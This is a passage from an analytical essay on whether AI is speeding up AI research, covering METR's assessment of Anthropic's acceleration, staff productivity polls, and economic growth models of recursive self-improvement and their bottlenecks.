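One of those assumptions is about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Suppose one model solves 80% of a test and the next solves 90%. The second model is slightly better if the extra tasks it solves are slightly harder than the rest, and much better if they are much harder. The scores are the same either way, so the analyst has to assume how much harder those tasks are. Different assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.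 The problem gets worse as models approach the maximum score on the available tests, as Anthropic's models increasingly do.

A speedup of 1.1 times would barely change the company's pace, while 2.9 times would mean almost three years of progress in one year. The benchmark scores alone are therefore much better evidence that progress has sped up than that its pace has doubled.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR gives two possible reasons why it is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look greater than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including those companies' models could hide some real progress. Bot Mutiny doesn't suggest that METR could tell which explanation was right.

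The comparison also depends on the starting period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If the company gained 10 points a year then but 12 would have been more normal, a rise to 19 points a year is a speed-up of about 1.6 times over the normal pace, rather than 1.9 times.

The estimate could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and says the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

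METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed. The conclusion rests partly on the redacted evidence. METR is unsure how far the speed-up extends to broader work that nobody can easily grade.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

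### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, because companies keep buying more chips. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute contributes about the same amount to its progress each year, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster. METR could look for such a change because it had figures for the compute that Anthropic used in each area of training.

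This rules out one cause but doesn't show that AI was responsible. Anthropic could have hired more people, found better data or had a run of good ideas. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

This number is a judgement, not a calculation that others could repeat. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project and has not seen the unredacted report, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share either. METR's case against training compute is therefore much stronger than its case for AI, at least for readers outside Anthropic.

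Suppose both figures are right. Progress has gone from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of that increase. Without AI's contribution, the rate would be

$$1.9-0.8\times 0.9=1.18.$$

AI progress would then be $1.9/1.18\approx 1.6$ times as fast as it would be without AI's help. The factor due to AI would be about 1.3 if the whole speed-up were 1.4, and about 2.1 if it were 3. The calculation is rough, since 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution grew, while the 80% refers to the end of that year.

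The 1.9 figure measures how much faster Anthropic is than it used to be, while the 1.6 figure measures how much slower it would be if it stopped using AI. The second matters more for recursive self-improvement, because better models by themselves can increase only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, not any part that comes from hiring.

### Why METR gives little weight to staff reports

Anthropic's employees think AI has made a much bigger difference to their own work, estimating a 12-fold gain on average. That figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which people voted by clicking on emoji. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that gain.

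METR called these polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and making one person faster doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much, because its experiments still have to wait for chips. One very high answer can also distort the average. If nine people say AI makes them 3 times as fast and one says 93 times, the average is 12.

It is also unclear what people are comparing. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because setting one up could take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now test many more ideas. An engineer who now runs twelve experiments instead of one might reasonably say she is twelve times as productive, but the extra eleven are probably worth less on average than the one she would have run anyway. She presumably used to skip them because they seemed less promising.

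METR had already doubted an Anthropic staff survey in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). The report used a survey of employees to argue that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR was therefore sceptical of a survey Anthropic had used to reassure people, as well as of surveys that made AI look powerful.

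Experiments should be better than surveys, but they have become harder to run. METR timed experienced programmers working on open-source software between February and June 2025 and found that those using AI tools took about 20% longer. In August 2025, it started a second experiment with more people and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their tasks without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the experiment would have missed some of the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

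The slowdown in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to late 2026, but it does show that you can't assume a tool speeds up work just because people like using it.

The amount of code people produce is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

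Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks we can learn a good deal from the figure. He argues that if new code is as good as the old code and no wordier, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A simple version shows how such an argument works. Suppose research output is proportional to $c^{s}$, where $c$ is the amount of code and $s$ is how much code matters compared with everything else that goes into research. If code and everything else matter equally, $s$ is one half, and eight times the code gives

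$$8^{1/2}\approx 2.8$$

times the output. If half of the new code is useless, the useful amount has grown only fourfold, and output merely doubles. Everything depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines can't show. AI can write long programs very cheaply, so the old relationship between the length of a program and its value may no longer hold.

These sources don't all measure the same thing, and their answers range from a fairly small gain to a twelvefold one. METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with many other figures.

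### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because its models now do too well on them.

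METR also read the private version of this report for its companion review. Brinsa says the private and public versions differ in tone. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

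Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but a reader of the public report could have thought the figure was 1.3. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so its complaint was about the speed of progress and the warning threshold.

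The figure of 2 matters to Anthropic because its policy for handling severe risks uses a doubling of progress as a warning sign. Cotra reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold in the document for its planned share sale. She thinks, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed it. METR's figures are too uncertain to reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so the dispute is partly about how sure a company should be before it says it has crossed the threshold.

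Anthropic also has reasons to be careful about what it says, though it isn't obvious which way they would bias its statements. Fast progress may attract investors, but it may also alarm governments and the public, particularly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The private and public versions of the risk report suggest that in August the company preferred the more cautious wording in public.

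McCandlish wrote on the day of METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its thresholds. The analysis could draw on everything METR had to leave out, but Anthropic would again decide what to disclose.

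### How much can the models do without people?

A company could use AI to double its pace and still be unable to continue without its researchers. The people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", early results that suggest such contributions could come soon.

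Anthropic's automation index tries to measure this. Chan and colleagues cite its figures, which show the share of work done with only high-level supervision rising from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The AI forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that an AI model would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

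The rise is very fast, but the index has some weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model's mistakes about what counts as leading a task would affect the result. The result also depends heavily on the definition. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 Anthropic study in which 132 engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. Yet seven months later the index put the share of work led by AI at about 1%, so handing over a tedious task evidently isn't the same as letting AI lead a piece of research.

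The index can't account for the whole speed-up either. Suppose that the 26% used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now takes none. People could then do the rest of the work in 74% of the time, which is a speed-up of

$$\frac{1}{0.74}\approx 1.35.$$

If progress has really been about 1.6 times as fast because of AI, AI must also be helping a good deal with the work that people still lead. This fits what METR heard in its interviews.

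Todd's forecast assumes that the next tasks will be as easy to automate as the previous ones. Companies probably automate the easiest work first, and the last few per cent may include the most important decisions, such as which idea to test in the next large training run. An index that measures the share of work automated could reach 90% while people still made nearly all of those decisions.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the level of a capable research assistant, but not Critical. The rating appears in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, published on 17 November 2026.

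The tests behind the rating, such as finding out why an experiment failed, cover work that an assistant might do. For each test, someone has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a good result. A model that did this work perfectly would save researchers a great deal of time, but the tests couldn't show whether it would have chosen the right experiment. OpenAI's figures for how many of its research tasks agents can complete have the same limitation, because people picked those tasks too.

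Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested something closer to research without people. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both.

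This result is much worse than the benchmark scores would suggest. The agents could write and run the code, so they didn't fail for lack of engineering skill. An automated system had earlier got a paper through peer review at a conference workshop, but workshop reviewers see only the finished paper and may know little about the exact question. The original researchers had worked on the same question, so they were much better placed to notice a weak experiment or a conclusion that didn't follow.

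They may also have been harder to please, since people who have spent months on a problem can be attached to their own way of solving it. And with only two papers, agents that could produce acceptable work on half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was similar, so the failure was probably not specific to one company's model.

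The two case studies don't contradict METR's finding. An agent that can do all the engineering for a research project might make a scientist several times as fast, if the scientist knows which project to do and can tell when the results are wrong. The same agent might still produce nothing worth publishing when left alone. Opus 4.8 is older than the internal models that METR counted in October, and one of those might do better on the same two questions.

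## Under what conditions would the process speed itself up?

The process speeds itself up only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI could double a company's pace of progress, as it may have done at Anthropic, but the pace might then never rise again. Better AI can do more research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed this as a fraction:

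$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

The rate of improvement is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort each further improvement takes. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but later the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows whenever the system gets better. If effort doubles while improvements become 1.5 times as hard, progress speeds up by a third. If they become three times as hard, it slows down by a third. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, partly because a system could quickly read much of what people have written. Today's models read it during pretraining, so they have already had most of that boost.

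Yudkowsky framed the problem as one of returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its extra intelligence to improve itself. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argued that human evolution shows no sign of sharply falling returns. But evolution works so differently from an AI company that we can infer little from it about the size of the return.

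Sceptics expect the growing difficulty of further improvements to outweigh AI's contribution. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, predicts more waste and repetition as companies add computing power and agents. He cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that the effort each improvement requires will probably rise with ability, so the loop might level off instead of accelerating. However, rising difficulty would stop an acceleration only if it grew faster than the AI's contribution.

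### The growth equation

Economists often combine the two effects into one number, $r$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{r}.$$

Here $A$ is ability, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is rising, and $k$ sets the pace at the start. The exponent $r$ determines how much faster a more able system improves. When ability doubles, the rate of improvement becomes $2^r$ times as high. But the next doubling also requires twice as large a gain, so it takes

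$$\frac{2}{2^{r}}=2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the last one.

If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though ability keeps rising. Above 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter. Suppose the first takes 12 months. At $r=1.2$, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last, and at $r=0.8$ each is 15% longer:

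| Doublings | Ability compared with the start | Months at $r=0.8$ | Months at $r=1$ | Months at $r=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 81 | 60 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| 20 | About a million | 1,210 | 240 | 87 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | Never | 93 |

The last figure comes from adding up all the doublings:

$$12+10.4+9.1+\dots=\frac{12}{1-2^{-0.2}}\approx 93.$$

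At $r=1.2$, the equation reaches infinity in less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such equations usually think the equations could accurately describe part of the process, until some limit takes over.

The human population has grown this way. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to $r=2$. The pattern eventually ended, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

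Here too, a strong loop and a weak one look similar at first. The second doubling takes about 10 months at $r=1.2$ and 14 months at $r=0.8$, but a millionfold gain takes about seven years at $r=1.2$ and a century at $r=0.8$.

### What determines the exponent

To work out where $r$ comes from, Ord uses a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

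In this model, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes research only $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

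Now suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of computing power $C$, twice as efficient software can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L=CA$. This gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

and therefore $r=1+\lambda-\beta$. The process speeds itself up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

If $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the extra labour from doubling the efficiency makes research 1.6 times as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 1.4. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and $r$ is 1.2. If $\beta$ is 0.9 instead, the increased difficulty slows research by a factor of nearly 1.9, and $r$ is 0.8.

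Ord points out that this models a labour explosion, since it adds more AI researchers but not smarter ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model assumes that another copy of an AI contributes as much as another human researcher. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps with speed, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. If this holds for AI research, $\lambda$ could be small. Naam also says there is less experimental data on this than he would like, and what there is comes from today's models.

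### What have researchers estimated?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also call their main number $r$, but they define it differently, as $\lambda/\beta$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Both numbers pass 1 when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, but they usually differ elsewhere. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, Ord's number is 1.2 and theirs is 1.4. Putting 1.4 into the growth equation would make the explosion much too fast.

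Their number is easier to estimate from history. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the number of researchers in each field. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. On their figures, AI that fully replaced human researchers could make progress accelerate without any more chips.

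Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the ratio at about 1. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and each implies a different ratio. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, so the table gives the result for both rates:

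| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Ratio if effort triples | Ratio if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining in general | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

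The estimates range from well below the threshold to well above it. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain. They also have poor data on how much computing power companies have used since 2024. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill attribute the experts' disagreement mainly to this lack of strong evidence.

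Another difficulty is deciding what to count as research effort. Eth and Davidson counted people, but researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments. If the added chips caused much of the past progress, automating only the researchers' work would speed up progress less than the historical ratio suggests.

The loop could also be stronger than these estimates suggest, because they leave out technological and economic feedback loops in the wider economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI ability became infinite within six years of AI taking over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has achieved.

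### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, any $r$ above 1 eventually leads to infinity. Ord shows that this is partly because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because a company has to finish a new model before that model can help build the next.

Take $r=2$, with ability and $k$ both starting at 1 and time measured in years. If improvement is continuous, ability reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvement arrives once a year, each gain is the square of the current ability, so ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability never reaches infinity, because a finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount.

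Ability can reach infinity in a limited time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If rounds take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, they all fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on ($12/n$ for round $n$), their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that ability cannot reach infinity in the second case, however much each round adds. In the first case, even a small fixed gain per round would be enough.

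The shrinking rounds in the first example resemble a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If AI systems took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling in speed would let them finish the next in half the time. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, computer speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, chip factories and training runs take some minimum time, which limits how short each doubling can get.

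Suppose that each round in the earlier example doubles ability, and that no round can take less than a month. At $r=1.2$, the minimum makes no difference for the first 18 doublings, which take about 85 months and multiply ability by about 262,000. After that, ability doubles once a month. By month 93, when it would have reached infinity without the minimum, it has doubled about 26 times, which multiplies it by about 67 million. With a three-month minimum, closer to the length of a large training run today, it would have doubled 17 times by then, which multiplies it by about 131,000.

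A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite improvement in a finite time, but not an intelligence explosion. A longer minimum gives people more time to react, because they have fewer systems to test each year.

Even with rounds of fixed length, growth can stay faster than exponential if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord describes a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued for a year, the system would improve about 310-fold. Its ability would never become infinite, though someone using the simple equation might take the rising growth rates as a sign that it would.

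Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then grow at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally slow near some ceiling. He stresses that progress can be dangerous without continually speeding up. If AI research became ten times as fast and stayed there, society would face a decade of progress every year.

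Ord's argument also implies that an explosion would be harder to detect early. Whether ability goes to infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can show whether it will. A company could find strongly increasing returns this year that disappear next year, or weak ones that later become strong.

Some measures of ability could reach infinity harmlessly. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at a task, even a simple one. METR's task lengths have a similar weakness, since a model could complete every task of the kind METR tests and still be worse than people at other things.

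### Is the loop strong enough now?

Ord's model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask what is happening while people still do much of it. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. To find out how close we are, they multiply three numbers:

$$\text{strength of the loop}=\rho\times q\times s.$$

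The first, $\rho$, is the return to research, the ratio they put at about 1. The second, $q$, is the extra research effort a company gets when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, $s$, is how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. They estimate $s$ at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1.

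The threshold for $q$ is therefore $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Suppose a company makes its algorithms twice as efficient and its next model scores 4.5 points higher. With a return to research of 1, doubling the efficiency again in the same time takes twice the research effort. The better model has to supply all the extra effort, so each of its 4.5 points must increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

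Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much a point has actually been worth. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI tools saved engineers any time at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

$$4^{1/16}\approx 1.09,$$

or about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the average return may have been lower still. But they also think the return has been rising, so the latest points may be worth more than the average.

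The conclusion is also sensitive to the first number. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. If efficiency has grown only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%. Two of the paper's economists describe its calibration as "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They are most uncertain about how much better AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

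A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. As with the savings in training time, each improvement leads to a smaller one. At a strength of 0.56, all the improvements, including the first, add up to about 2.3 times the first. So AI could roughly double the pace of progress while the loop was well below the threshold, but the process would gradually slow down without people or growing supplies of chips.

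A loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, but another tenfold improvement saves less than 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They also think AI's progress at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, could accelerate without AI becoming much better at most other work. Such an acceleration could still leave AI far short of superintelligence.

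### Why does Naam get a much lower figure?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which would put its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times as strong. The gap is surprising because Naam refers readers to their model in a chart of the loop's strength.

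The difference must therefore come mainly from the numbers put into the model. If we keep their values for the first and third numbers, Naam's estimate corresponds to about 1.5% to 3% more research effort per point. Over 16 points, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Someone who distrusts those reports, as METR does, could reasonably choose a figure in that range. A lower return to research would also reduce the strength, and Naam emphasizes that ideas are getting harder to find.

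In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than the trends predicted. If higher benchmark scores help real research less than they seem to, $q$ will be small. But Naam relies heavily on OpenAI data, and says he uses little if any from Anthropic because Anthropic has not released figures of the same detail and quality.

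METR's November assessment does cover Anthropic, and its central figures imply that AI makes the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Cotra's conversion method implies that algorithms would have to improve about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast to produce that speed-up. If research effort has to rise by the same factor, the increase spread over 16 points is about 4% to 5% a point. If duplicated work means that effort has to rise by the square of that factor, the increase is 8% to 10% a point. The loop's strength would then be between about 0.3 and 0.6.

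On this rough calculation, METR's figures support a stronger loop than Naam's but do not push Cunningham and colleagues' estimate past the threshold. If progress is three times as fast as before, the top of the range METR considers plausible, the loop's strength could come close to 1. The 16-point gap is probably too small for Anthropic's newest internal models, and a larger gap would lower the result. But if most of the speed-up came with the latest models, averaging over the whole period would understate how much each point now adds to the speed-up.

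The October staff polls would give a higher estimate. A 12-fold gain over 16 points is about 17% per point, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, and the newest models are probably more than 16 points ahead, which would make the gain per point smaller.

METR's figures are even weaker evidence about the return to research, which also depends on how fast research effort has grown. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports one objection to METR's finding: Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models are improving. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for its finding, but the return to research also depends on the chips that run experiments and AI agents. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to running coding models grew 100-fold in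 six months. If efficiency and research effort both now grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return is still 1.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research. They suggest that companies publish these figures, along with what they spend on staff and experiments. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many people, twice as many chips, or both.

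## What limits how far the process can go?

Even if recursive self-improvement accelerates, it will slow down when it runs short of something AI can't supply fast enough. Researchers disagree about whether the first shortage would be of human work, chips for experiments, good judgement, facts about the outside world or new ideas. Some of these limits would stop an intelligence explosion early, while others might not stop it until AI had become millions of times more efficient.

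### The work that doesn't get faster

AlphaEvolve's faster code cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because everything else took as long as before. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days' work go 12 times faster. The 90 days shrink to 7.5 and the other 10 stay as they are, so the project takes 17.5 days. That is only 5.7 times as fast.

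| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 12 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 50 | 100 |

As an illustration, suppose AI made 55% of the work at Anthropic 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The work as a whole would go about twice as fast, so staff could feel 12 times as productive even though the company's progress had only doubled. Even an infinitely fast AI doing the same 55% would make the whole only about 2.2 times as fast.

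The usual reply is that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as AI improves. Better models take over more of the work, and companies reorganise the rest around what AI does cheaply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model of research, where each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the human share by $\mu$%. If $\mu$ is 1, the technology has to become twice as good to halve that share, which doubles Amdahl's maximum. If $\mu$ is 0.25, it has to become 16 times as good.

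The last few tasks therefore matter far more than the first ones. Raising the share of work that is automated from 50% to 90% increases the maximum speed-up from 2 times to 10 times, and raising it from 90% to 99% increases the maximum to 100 times. METR found no major bottleneck likely to hold Anthropic back over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. A severe bottleneck could still appear later, once AI has taken over most of the easily automated work.

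### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments, the researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and learn more from each result. But they might run out of questions they could answer without a large training run.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows what $\sigma$ implies for research if labour and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed.

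| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | About 250,000 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the result is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. An elasticity of 1 gives the square-root rule that Cotra used. Below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are, but the ceiling can be very high, such as 512 times the starting level at 0.9.

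*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so the paper examines how far each firm shifted from employees to computing power. Its main estimate is 2.58, which means that a firm would use about six times as much computing power per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of computing. If $\sigma$ is that high, more thinking could replace experiments fairly easily.

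They also tried counting experiments instead of computing power. Results from a small model may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger, so useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. Computing got cheaper, but the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

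The two estimates have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, growth in Whitfill and Wu's model can accelerate endlessly only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because a human research team of constant size could then set off an explosion too.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run hardly changed in a decade. They also calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain it, which partly built in a close statistical fit. Their staff numbers included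 people who did no research. They present the results cautiously and don't claim to know which estimate is right.

AI might also change the answer by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If a run a thousandth of the size gives reliable results, a company can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's calculation treats the gain from using small runs as fixed, so it doesn't cover an AI that is much better than people at such predictions.

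Later models haven't produced a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves computing power for experiments and training out of its account of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues show how a shortage of either could weaken the loop, and add that a shortage of human labour or of computing power to run the AI researchers could also do so. A company might have plenty of computing power for one use and too little for another, although it can move some chips between uses.

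### Judgement and complexity

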